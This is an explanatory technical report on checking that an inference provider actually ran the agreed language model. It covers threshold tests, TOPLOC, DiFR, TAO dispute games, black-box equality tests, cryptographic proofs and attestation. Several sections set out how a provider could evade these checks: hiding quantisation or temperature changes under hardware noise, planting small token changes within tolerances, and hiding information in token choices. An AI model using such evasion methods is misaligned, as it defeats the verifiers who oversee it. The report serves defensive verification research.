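Karvonen and colleagues treat the decision as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that B followed the specification and the two results differ only because of numerical noise. The alternative is that B changed something, such as the weights, the precision or the temperature. A reduces the differences over a batch of tokens to a single score and rejects the batch if the score is above a threshold.

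A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one lets cheating through. To choose the threshold, A runs the agreed model on machines it trusts and records the scores. If A is willing to reject 1% of honest batches, it sets it at the 99th percentile of those scores.

Suppose 99% of honest batches score below 0.010 on an A100, below 0.015 on an H100 and below 0.030 with another company's inference engine. An unauthorised 8-bit setting typically scores 0.020, and a 4-bit model scores 0.050. If A accepts only the two GPUs, a threshold of 0.015 catches both kinds of cheating. If A also accepts the other engine, the threshold has to rise to 0.030, and most 8-bit batches pass, even those from an A100.

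So if A wants 99% of honest batches from every type of machine to pass, adding a new type can raise the threshold but never lower it. A could instead pool all the honest scores and set the threshold at their 99th percentile, but then most of the false alarms might fall on one type of machine. If a tenth of the trusted runs come from the noisiest machine, a 1% false alarm rate overall could mean rejecting 10% of that machine's honest work.

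A separate threshold for each type of machine would be fairer, but A would have to know which type B used, and a dishonest provider would claim to have the noisiest type.

### TOPLOC

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B produces a final list of 4,096 numbers, from which it computes the logits. The provider records the 128 largest of these numbers at every 32nd token, and the verifier later recomputes them in one fast pass over the text.

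TOPLOC uses the largest values because rounding affects them least in proportion to their size. A rounding error of 0.01 hardly matters to a sum of 8, but if the terms nearly cancel and the sum is only 0.01, the same error can double it or reduce it to zero. In a test with 2,000 prompts, the exponents (powers of two) agreed for 99.2% of the 64 largest values at one position in the text, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 values.

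Because a hash can't show that two results are close, TOPLOC stores these values as a polynomial. Suppose the two largest values are 5, at position 3 in the list, and 13, at position 7. The line y = 2x − 1 passes through both points, so the provider needs to store only the numbers 2 and −1. If the verifier also finds its two largest values at positions 3 and 7, it puts these positions into the formula, gets 5 and 13, and compares them with its own values.

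With 128 points, the provider stores the 128 coefficients of a longer polynomial. It calculates them in whole-number arithmetic, so the encoding adds no rounding. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, while storing all the values would take 262 kilobytes.

The verifier rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents agree, it compares the remaining digits and rejects the record if their average difference is more than 10 units in the last place or their median difference is more than 8.

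Ong and colleagues tested three models on an A100 and on one or two RTX 4090s, with each setup checking the others. At most 20 exponents differed. Changing the GPU had little effect. Up to 16 exponents differed when an A100 checked an A100's work, and up to 18 when a 4090 checked it. Changing the attention kernel raised the maximum to 28, but the maximum was also 28 in a test with FlashAttention on both sides. Much of the difference therefore probably came from reading the text in one pass instead of generating it.

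Cheating produced much larger differences. When the provider ran another model, at least 125 exponents differed. When it secretly added an instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 did. The limits separated every honest case from every dishonest one, but Ong and colleagues chose them after looking at the error statistics from these tests, which makes the result less impressive.

They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and suggest that telling the two apart might require the provider and the checker to use the same hardware and attention kernel. A customer could also search for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors and make an honest provider fail the check.

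### Scoring each token with a shared seed

TOPLOC requires the provider to record and send extra data. Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, needs only the text and the seed. With the Gumbel-max trick, a verifier that has the seed can add the same noise to its logits as the provider did and measure how far B's token fell short of the one it expected:

d = [z(v) + T·g(v)] − [z(c) + T·g(c)]

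Here v is the token the verifier would have picked, c is the token that B claims, z is the verifier's logit, g is the noise and T is the temperature. If both sides picked the same token, d is zero.

In the refund example, the logits are 2.5 for `lookup_order`, 1.35 for `escalate_case`, 1.0 for `ask_clarify` and −1.0 for `deny_request`. Suppose T is 1 and the seed produces noise of 0.10, 1.20, 0.30 and −0.20. The totals are 2.60, 2.55, 1.30 and −1.20, so A expects `lookup_order`. If B returns `escalate_case`, the score is 0.05, which rounding could easily explain. If B returns `deny_request`, the score is 3.80, which is much more suspicious.

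Sometimes B returns a token that A's sampler would have discarded before the draw because its probability was too low. The score is then infinite, so the verifier replaces it with a fixed maximum before averaging the scores over the batch.

Honest providers sometimes choose tokens that the verifier would have discarded, so such a token doesn't prove cheating. For the two eight-billion-parameter models in the study, this happened with about one in 2,000 tokens. If these cases are independent, a rule that rejected any answer containing one would reject almost 40% of honest 1,000-token answers.

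### How many tokens it takes

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, each in nine configurations. The reference was the inference engine vLLM on one H200. Four other honest configurations used four H200s, one A100, four A100s, or Hugging Face's inference code on an H200. Each of the remaining four broke the specification in one way:

- The provider stored the weights in 4 bits.
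- It kept the stored results for earlier tokens in 8 bits (an FP8 cache).
- It sampled at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.
- It used the wrong seed.

The models answered 2,000 prompts in up to 512 tokens each, and the verifier checked every answer using the reference configuration. For the two smaller models, about 99% of tokens matched in every honest configuration. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the match rate ranged from 95% to 99.9%, so the figure of over 98% doesn't hold for every honest configuration.

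Cheating left most tokens unchanged too. With 4-bit weights, 92% to 93% of tokens still matched. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% matched, because the model often gives one token such a high probability that the sampling noise makes no difference. The verifier therefore has to check many tokens to detect a pattern.

Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9993. A stricter version counts only thresholds that reject at most 1% of honest batches:

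| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

If B's refund answers are about 300 tokens long, A could usually detect 4-bit weights from a single answer. A might need more than 30 answers to detect the FP8 cache, and it would then know that something was wrong with the batch but not which answers were affected. A can never detect the temperature change from the average score.

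### What mixed hardware hides

When the verifier and provider both used the reference setup, Token-DiFR detected even the temperature change within a few thousand tokens. For the two smaller models, adding other GPUs and engines to the honest group made almost no difference. The trouble came with Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose scores varied more between honest setups:

| Setup for Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tokens that match | Average score | Tokens the verifier would have discarded, per 10,000 |
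|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, one H200 (reference) | 99.9% | 0.00 | 1 |
| Honest, four H200s | 98% | 0.00 | 11 |
| Honest, one A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 11 |
| Honest, Hugging Face code on an H200 | 95% | 0.06 | 24 |
| FP8 cache, H200 | 96% | 0.02 | 40 |
| 4-bit weights, H200 | 93% | 0.05 | 114 |
| Temperature 1.1, H200 | 99% | 0.00 | 40 |

The average scores exclude the discarded tokens. On these scores, an honest provider using an A100 looks the same as a provider using an H200 with an unauthorised FP8 cache, and an honest provider running Hugging Face code looks worse than a provider using 4-bit weights. The provider with the wrong temperature matches more tokens than the honest provider using an A100.

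Karvonen and colleagues couldn't say whether the cause was the model's mixture-of-experts design or the software. They excluded the Hugging Face runs from the main honest group because their differences were as large as those from the FP8 cache. With those runs included, the FP8 cache also became hard to detect. Four-bit weights remained easy to detect, probably because B chose many tokens that the verifier would have discarded.

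The average score also missed a simulated bug in which the sampler ignored the probabilities on 1% of tokens and chose at random between the two most likely. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest differences between an A100 and an H200 masked these occasional bad choices.

To find this bug, Karvonen and colleagues changed how they combined the scores. They set all but the top 0.01% to zero, capped the extremes and averaged the results. With 10,000 tokens, this separated buggy batches from honest ones perfectly.

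The published scores suggest why this worked. The buggy sampler chose about 31 tokens per 10,000 that the verifier would have discarded, compared with at most 12 for the honest vLLM setups. When the leading token has a probability above 95%, nucleus sampling discards the runner-up, but the buggy sampler still picks it half the time. A temperature of 1.1 produced about 40 such tokens per 10,000, so the same method might also catch that change, though the published test covers only the bug.

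Another measure, cross-entropy, did detect the temperature change. It averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier's model gives each of B's tokens, and doesn't need the seed. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which raised the average from 0.27 to 0.29.

But a provider can easily defeat a check that uses only cross-entropy. If it serves 4-bit weights, it can lower the temperature until the average looks right. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, cross-entropy did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the change. They recommend running several measures at once, which takes little extra computation because all of them use the same logits. Whoever runs the checks would have to set the thresholds together, since several tests with a 1% false alarm rate each can have a combined rate above 1%.

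They also suggest a simpler way to choose a threshold. A can take one reference machine, introduce a small change that A would tolerate, such as an FP8 cache, and accept anything that scores no worse. A then doesn't have to test every GPU that B might own. But A can't detect an FP8 cache this way, and honest providers whose software changes the results more than that cache does will still fail.

In November 2025 they tried the method on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. They asked for greedy answers, so they didn't need a shared seed. Groq's scores were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A provider could cheat such a test by running the proper model only when a customer asks for greedy answers.

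### Random projections

Activation-DiFR, from the same researchers, compares internal values as TOPLOC does but compresses them differently. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, with k rows and D columns, where D is the number of internal values and k is much smaller. The provider sends f = Pa, where a is its list of values. The verifier multiplies P by its own list and measures the distance between the two results.

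This works because a random projection roughly preserves relative distances. The rows of P are perpendicular and have length 1, so projecting typically multiplies the squared distance by about k/D. If two lists of 4,096 values are 8 apart and k is 32, their projections will typically be about 8 × √(32/4,096) ≈ 0.7 apart. Lists twice as far apart will usually have projections about twice as far apart, so the verifier can compare 32 numbers instead of 4,096.

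A model's internal values reveal small changes even when the chosen token stays the same. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997.

The check required much more data when the provider and verifier used different hardware. For a verifier on an H200 to detect the FP8 cache with an AUC of 0.999, a provider on an H200 had to send about 0.28 bytes per token. A provider on an A100 had to send 7.25 bytes, about 26 times as much. TOPLOC needed 0.56 bytes per token with the H200 provider and 32 with the A100 provider.

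### TAO and limits for single operations

TOPLOC and DiFR compare results near the end of the computation, where rounding from every layer has combined. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate limit on differences for each operation in the model, such as one matrix multiplication.

For each operation, TAO has a limit based on theory and one based on measurements. The theoretical limit follows from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, each operation rounds by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴ of its result. Adding n numbers one at a time takes k = n − 1 additions, and the total error is at most:

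ku / (1 − ku) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

For 4,097 numbers whose absolute values add up to 1,000, the worst-case limit is about 0.24. Reaching it would require every rounding error to have the same sign, which almost never happens. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they mostly cancel, and the limit falls to about 4u√k times the same sum, or 0.015, which holds with a probability of at least 99.93%.

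To measure real differences, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on an A100, an H100, an RTX 4090 and an RTX 6000. For each operation, they compared every pair of GPUs and recorded the median and other percentiles of the difference. They took the largest value over all pairs and inputs and tripled it as a safety margin. Four GPUs make six pairs, and a fifth would add four more, any of which could raise the maximum. For the two language models they examined, the measured differences were still 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

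Like EigenAI, TAO accepts a result unless someone challenges it in time. A challenger reruns the model and starts a dispute game if the output differs from the provider's by more than the measured limits. The provider divides the model into several consecutive parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger reruns them and picks the first part whose output is too far off. The provider then divides that part again, and they continue until they reach a single operation.

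If the provider's output is outside the theoretical limit, correct arithmetic could not have produced it, and the provider loses the dispute. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the output is within the measured limits. The committee's machines can be much smaller than the provider's, but most committee members have to be honest.

Unlike Verde's game, TAO's looks only for differences above the limits, so it can ignore ordinary rounding differences in the early layers and still find cheating in a later one.

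With two parts per round, the games took 11 to 13 rounds for models of 1,000 to 5,000 operations. Eight to twelve parts per round worked best in practice. The challenger's total computation was 0.39 to 1.24 times that of one ordinary pass through the model.

When nobody challenges the result, TAO slows Qwen3-8B by about 0.3%. But both versions in this comparison use 32-bit arithmetic, so the figure leaves out the much larger slowdown from switching from the usual 16 bits.

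False alarms also increase the deposit a provider has to risk. Suppose cheating saves the provider C, and the scheme catches a cheat with probability d and wrongly punishes an honest provider with probability f. Honesty is more profitable only if the penalty is greater than C / (d − f). If cheating saves $1 and d is 5%, a false alarm rate of 0.1% requires a penalty of just over $20, while a rate of 4% requires one of more than $100. Once f reaches d, no penalty can make honesty more profitable, because honest providers lose their deposits at least as often as cheats do.

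### Can small errors add up to a different answer?

A provider that knows TAO's limits might change every operation slightly, staying within each limit, so that the changes together produce a different answer. Yao and colleagues tested this attack with an optimisation method that searched for the most damaging combination of small changes.

The attack never succeeded on any of the three models with the measured limits, even when those limits were made three times looser. With the probabilistic theoretical limits, it changed Qwen3-8B's next token to the intended one in up to 2.4% of attempts. With the worst-case limits, it succeeded in up to 12.6% of attempts on Qwen3-8B and up to 58.6% on BERT-large, an older language model. The measured limits caused no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 0.3%.

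The attack's failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the targets were hard to reach. For each text, Yao and colleagues divided the possible next tokens into five groups by how far their logits were below that of the most likely token, then picked one target at random from each group. Even the nearest group covers a fifth of the vocabulary. The reported averages imply that targets in that group started about 18 logits behind, and the attack typically narrowed the gap by 0.77.

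An attacker who only wants the second-ranked token often needs a much smaller shift. In the comparison of the A100, L40S and H100, the top two tokens were less than 0.1 apart at about 1% of positions. A shift of 0.77 would probably change many of those choices. If B has a reason to prefer `escalate_case`, and that action is nearly tied with `lookup_order`, TAO's limits may not stop B from switching to it.

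Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing on a tie-break rule in advance. For example, if several tokens are within 0.1 of the top token, the provider must take the first in alphabetical order. B could no longer choose freely among them. But honest machines could still disagree about whether a gap is 0.0999 or 0.1001, and gaps around 0.1 are probably about as common as gaps around zero. A challenger would have to accept either token in such a case.

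TAO's tests covered only Nvidia GPUs and 32-bit arithmetic. The method should in principle extend to TPUs, but each combination of hardware and software would need new measurements. An honest provider that installs a new library before anyone has measured it could face a dispute. Bfloat16 values have 16 fewer binary digits than 32-bit values, so the limits would have to be much looser, and an attacker could alter results more without being detected.

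### Testing a service without the seed

All these methods need the model's weights, so A can't use them to check a closed model such as GPT-5. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that needs only text. A collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted source, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. The trusted source can be the model's official service, or the same service at an earlier date.

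They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. They then calculate:

M = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

If answers within each set agree at 20 positions on average, but answers from different sets agree at only 17, M is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If both sets come from the same model, M should be near zero. To learn how large M can get by chance, the tester repeatedly draws two sets from the trusted source and computes M.

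With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a change. The changes included 4-bit and 8-bit weights and a hidden watermark. The test was poor at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. This is useful to a group with mixed hardware, because a test that barely detects a change of precision should rarely flag the smaller differences between GPUs.

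In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Llama models and found that 11 had output distributions that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At their 5% significance level, they would expect one or two false alarms. Some services differed more from the published weights than a different model would have. Each test cost less than a dollar.

A dishonest provider might recognise the repeated prompts and answer them with the proper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each question only once and can use ordinary questions. The verifier generates many answers to the same question with its own copy of the model. It scores each answer by how high the answer's tokens ranked among the model's predictions, then finds where the score of the service's answer falls among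 the scores of its own answers.

If 37 of 100 local answers have a lower score, the service's answer gets 0.37. Over many questions, these numbers should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the service runs the same model. If the service tends to pick tokens that the real model ranks lower, the numbers will bunch near 1. Zhu and colleagues found that, with the same number of paid requests, their test detected changes more reliably than the one by Gao and colleagues, including when the provider swapped the model for only some requests. But their test requires a local copy of the model, so it can't check GPT-5 either. Karvonen and colleagues note that it doesn't reliably detect 8-bit weights.

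In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used the test by Gao and colleagues alongside their own fingerprints to check three unofficial resellers. At one reseller, the services sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed measurably from the official versions' answers. Zhang and colleagues warn that passing the test would not have certified the service, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

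A can't use any of these tests to determine whether B used the right model for a particular refund. The tests can detect that a service's outputs differ in general, but a single planted account number would barely change the distribution.

### Cheating within the limit

Any tolerance leaves B some room to change its output without failing the check, and when the tolerance has to cover mixed hardware, a provider whose hardware matches A's can have the most room. Suppose A's threshold for Qwen3-30B-A3B allows an average score of 0.02 so that honest A100s can pass. If B uses an H200 like A's, its honest average is close to zero. Over 1,000 tokens, B can add up to 20 points of deliberate changes, enough for five tokens that score 4 each.

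A could also set a limit on individual tokens, but honest A100s exceed a score of 4 about once in 1,000 tokens. One changed digit in an account number might therefore pass as noise. Such a change would be much harder to hide with Qwen3-8B, because only about one honest token in 100,000 scores above 4.5. With either model, A could look more closely at the few tokens that name an action, an account or an amount. The provider could also use any variation the check still allows to hide information in its choice of tokens.

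Checks on internal values still don't show how B chose the text. As Ong and colleagues acknowledge, B could write it with a small model and then run the large one over it once. This would save compute, because the large model would only read the text, which takes less compute than writing it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that B would gain little, since it still has to run the large model. But if reading takes a fifth as much compute as writing, and the small model needs a tenth as much as the large one, B would use 30% of the compute that honest generation takes and still pass.

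Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining Activation-DiFR and Token-DiFR in critical applications. Activation-DiFR can detect a change to the weights within a few tokens, and Token-DiFR can detect text that the agreed sampler wouldn't have produced. The combination works only if B lets A set the seed and uses a sampler that A can reproduce. They haven't tested it with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or replace. B would have to record whether the large model accepted each drafted token, because the sampling rule depends on it.

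## Do cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation remove the need for identical machines?

To check an answer, agent A has so far had to repeat part of the computation or find someone who could. Agent B can instead send evidence with the answer, either a cryptographic proof that the agreed model gives this answer or a report of the software B was running, signed by B's chip. A then doesn't need B's type of GPU or the model's weights. But a proof covers only one exactly specified version of the model, and A can trust a signed report only as far as it trusts the chip maker.

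### What a proof of inference states

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as an equation:

y = F(W, x, r)

Here x is the prompt, r is a random seed that B did not choose, W is the model's weights, F is the procedure for running the model and y is the answer. B first publishes a commitment to W, a short code that fixes the weights much as a hash would. With each answer, B then sends a proof that the committed weights give y.

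A can check such a claim with far less work than it took to compute the answer. Matrix multiplication has a well-known shortcut. Suppose B claims that multiplying the matrices M and N gives P. A picks a random list of numbers v and checks whether:

M(Nv) = Pv

The two sides are always equal if P is correct, and almost always differ if even one entry of P is wrong. For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, computing the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications of single numbers, while the shortcut takes about 50 million.

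Proof systems use related methods for the whole model. B commits to the intermediate values of the computation, and A checks equations between them at random points. For steps such as exponentials, B proves that each input and output appear together in an agreed table. The random numbers come from a hash of what B has already committed to, so B can't pick convenient numbers, and anyone can check the proof later without contacting B.

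All of A's work is hashing and whole-number arithmetic, which every processor does identically. A laptop can therefore check an answer from an H100.

The proof does not show which machine computed the answer. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that such a proof shows only that the provider holds a valid record of the computation. B could generate the answer on one machine and the record on another, but B would save nothing because this would cost at least as much as honest inference.

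### Why the arithmetic question returns

The shortcut works only with exact arithmetic. If B's GPU had rounded the entries of P, the two sides would differ slightly even though B was honest. Most proof systems therefore replace the floating-point model with one that uses whole numbers.

Sable's numbers also wrap around, at the prime 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1. If they wrapped around at 13, 9 + 7 would give 3, and a dishonest prover might pass off 3 as the true total. To prevent this, Sable's proof limits the size of every number. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 2²⁹, which is still below the prime.

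The whole-number version is a different function from the original model, and B has to serve that version if it wants to prove its answers. Solberg compared it with the usual 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B and with an ordinary 8-bit one:

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Top token agrees with the 16-bit version | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
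| 8-bit floating point | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Sable's whole numbers | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

Sable changed the top token at 13.7% of positions. Tritify changed it at only about 0.6%, but on a much smaller model and with weights stored far more precisely. Sable multiplies 8-bit numbers to limit the computation the proof requires. Solberg estimates that using 12 bits in one part of attention would remove about a third of the loss in prediction quality but increase proving time by 30% to 68%.

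A model's behavior can change with little effect on its benchmark score. On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the whole-number version of Qwen3-32B began 527 answers in a step-by-step style, while the 16-bit version began 92 that way. The whole-number version's score was only slightly lower, at 92.2% compared with 93.9%.

The whole-number version is practical to serve. It generated text slightly faster than the 8-bit version when handling a single request, and at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed when handling 32 at once. Reading the 32 prompts took 2.7 times as long, which Solberg attributes partly to a less developed engine.

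A group of agents that adopted Sable could therefore mix hardware freely, as long as every provider computed the same whole-number function. The group would standardise the arithmetic instead of the machines, much as it would with RepOps or tritify. But with the proof, A would no longer have to rerun anything.

### FlashProve

The largest model with a published proof system of this kind is Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic released the system, FlashProve, in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

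FlashProve also replaces the model with a whole-number version, made from a 4-bit release of the weights, and uses tables for the steps that aren't sums or products. Its proofs hide the weights. The published prover is written in C++ and CUDA, so it needs an Nvidia GPU, but the whole-number arithmetic isn't specific to Nvidia. The verifier needs only an ordinary processor.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports these measurements:

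| | FlashProve on one H100 |
|---|---|
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check it | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| GPU time compared with vLLM | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load |

FlashProve reached 110 tokens per second with 24 requests in a batch. At that speed, a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds of GPU time, but the whole batch takes nearly four minutes, so A would get B's refund decision well before the proof.

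The figure of 72 overstates the overhead of proving a long answer because it is relative to vLLM reading text. Generating text is typically 3 to 10 times slower than reading it, so the overhead relative to generating every token might be 7 to 24 times.

By default, a FlashProve proof shows only that a single token is the one the whole-number model ranks highest after the preceding text. If B planted a false account number earlier in the answer, the proof would still be valid. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored answer, apparently with no measurable loss of speed, but it then applies a looser rule that allows tokens other than the top one. Neither option checks the random draw in sampling. Sable does, and it also checks that B didn't cut the answer short.

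Rounding still matters if B keeps its usual floating-point software. Solberg reports that FlashProve's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. Under the default rule, an honest provider of the 16-bit model could therefore not prove roughly one answer in every 11 to 15. Exact agreement over a whole answer is much rarer. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 answers from ordinary floating-point inference matched the whole-number model's top token at every position.

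FlashProve is a research prototype. It works only with mixture-of-experts models and handles at most 1,024 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). It doesn't hide the model's architecture, and the time it takes to make a proof might leak information about the weights. The developers proved the protocol's security with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the fast code match. Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve for Claude.

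### How the cost has fallen

An earlier system, zkLLM, took roughly 15 minutes to prove a run of Llama 2 13B on 2,048 tokens, according to *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024). That is about 2.3 tokens per second. FlashProve is almost 50 times as fast on a model that uses slightly more parameters per token, though the hardware may not be comparable. Another system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, according to Anthropic's own comparison. FlashProve's speed corresponds to about nine seconds for the same number of tokens.

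The best cryptographic proof systems can now feasibly prove inference by large models, and they are no longer thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, a run that Solberg prices at 6.4 cents. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described proofs as that slow and as infeasible for large models.

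Sable's simpler design results in larger proofs and less secrecy. Each proof takes up between 106 and 477 MiB and reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them entirely, so the current version suits only open models.

### Proving that the rounding was small enough

Song tries to avoid the whole-number model. In FlashProve-Next, B runs its normal floating-point software and commits to a record of the intermediate values. The proof then shows that each output in a random sample of operations is within an agreed rounding limit. The limits serve the same purpose as those in TAO, but A never sees the weights or the values.

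By default, the system is meant to catch a provider if at least half of the computation, weighted by the work each part takes, is wrong. If exactly half is wrong, 105 random samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success. Song takes 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in total. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would require 2,073 samples in total and about 6.6 times the proving work.

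This would reliably expose B if it answered with a much smaller model. But B could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the text from the guarantee, so it doesn't cover a planted account number.

The limits caused no false alarms in 1.85 million blocks of matrix operations on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, but a provider using TPUs would need limits that fit its own kernels. The system is also still at an early stage. A proof for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B model took 450 seconds of GPU time, and the argument that the fastest version keeps the weights secret is incomplete.

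### Attestation step by step

With attestation, A doesn't check the computation. It checks what B's machine was running, using a signed report that works roughly as follows:

1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, it hashes the firmware, operating system and inference software. For a model service, the hashes should also cover the weights and settings. Changing one byte changes the result.
2. **Signature.** A sends B a random number. The chip signs the hashes together with this number, using a private key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The random number stops B from sending an old report.
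3. **The vendor's root key.** A follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key to a root key that belongs to the manufacturer. This shows that the signature came from a genuine chip.
4. **The verifier's policy.** A compares the hashes with a list of versions it accepts and decides whether to trust the machine.

The report describes a machine, so B still has to connect it to a particular answer. The measured software can create a signing key inside its protected memory, have the chip include that key in the report, and then sign each prompt and answer with it. Without this link, B could show A a report from a good machine and send an answer from another.

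A never compares logits or tokens, so if B and C have different GPUs and choose different actions at a near-tie, A can accept both answers. Rounding differences cause no false alarms, and neither provider needs a special version of the model.

A needs a list of acceptable hashes instead, and has to update it whenever a provider installs new software. Someone also has to establish what each hash stands for. A can do this itself if the software and weights are open. For a closed model, A might rely on an outside evaluator who tested the model and published its hash.

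An approved hash doesn't mean the software works. The version of vLLM that lost most of Kimi K2's tool calls could have produced a valid attestation report, and so could the servers on which Claude's most likely token sometimes disappeared.

A also has to trust every chip maker in the group. If B's machine combines an AMD processor with an Nvidia GPU, A relies on both companies' root keys and firmware. Secure hardware also has known physical weaknesses, which matter because the machine's owner is often the party A wants to check.

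Song objects that attestation ties a service to certain GPUs and doesn't extend to TPUs or Trainium. The claim about TPUs seems too strong. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Google's Private AI Compute serves models on a protected TPU platform, and a machine receives its credentials only after its attestation matches Google's "internal reference values". But because those values are internal, an outside agent would have to trust Google's decision about a machine instead of making its own.

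### TRACE

Chip makers and cloud companies format their attestation reports differently, so a group of mixed machines may need separate software for each format. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification meant to give them a common record. The confidential-computing company OPAQUE developed it and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026.

According to OPAQUE (2026), a record covers the software that ran, the policies in force, the types of data involved and the tools an agent called. It combines several existing standards:

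| Standard | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| RATS (RFC 9334) | The roles of the machine that reports, the verifier that judges the report, and the party that relies on the judgement |
| EAT (RFC 9711) | A format for the signed claims |
| EAR | A format for the verifier's result |
| SLSA | Where the software came from and how someone built it |
| SPIFFE | The identity of the running program |
| SCITT | A log that makes later changes to the record visible |

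OPAQUE names AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi as founding collaborators. Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which design most of the AI chips discussed so far, are not on the list. The original announcement said an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later reported that OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation had removed all mention of the group from their statements.

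OPAQUE reports more than 135,000 downloads of the reference library in its first ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the download count doesn't show how many companies use the library.

OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says the record lets people prove what AI agents "actually did". That proof is only as trustworthy as the measured software. The chip can attest to a program's hash, but it cannot independently verify which tools the program called or how sensitive the data was. If the logging code omits a payment, the chip may still sign the incomplete record.

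A valid record also doesn't prove that the model's answer was right, that the policy was sensible or that another machine would give the same answer. OPAQUE's description includes none of the details needed for an exact rerun, such as the batch size at each step. TRACE could make reports from different vendors easier to read and compare, but A would still have to decide which vendors to trust.

### Proofs and attestation compared

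| | Proof of inference | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the provider | Tens of times the GPU time of ordinary inference | No repeated computation and no proof |
| Cost to the verifier | Seconds to about a minute on a processor, plus a large download | Checking signatures and maintaining a list of hashes |
| Hardware the provider needs | In principle any; current provers run on Nvidia GPUs | Chips with protected memory and signing keys |
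| Arithmetic | The agreed whole-number model, or floating point within set limits | The provider's normal arithmetic |
| Secrecy of the weights | FlashProve hides them; Sable doesn't | The verifier sees only a hash |
| What the verifier must trust | The cryptography and the verifier's code | Each chip maker, the firmware and the approved software |

Attestation is cheaper for a service that handles millions of requests, and Google already uses it in production. It is also easier to adopt, since the provider keeps its existing kernels and may only need to move them to supported machines. But someone who stole one signing key could forge reports for any answer, and the theft of a manufacturer's root key could discredit every machine it made.

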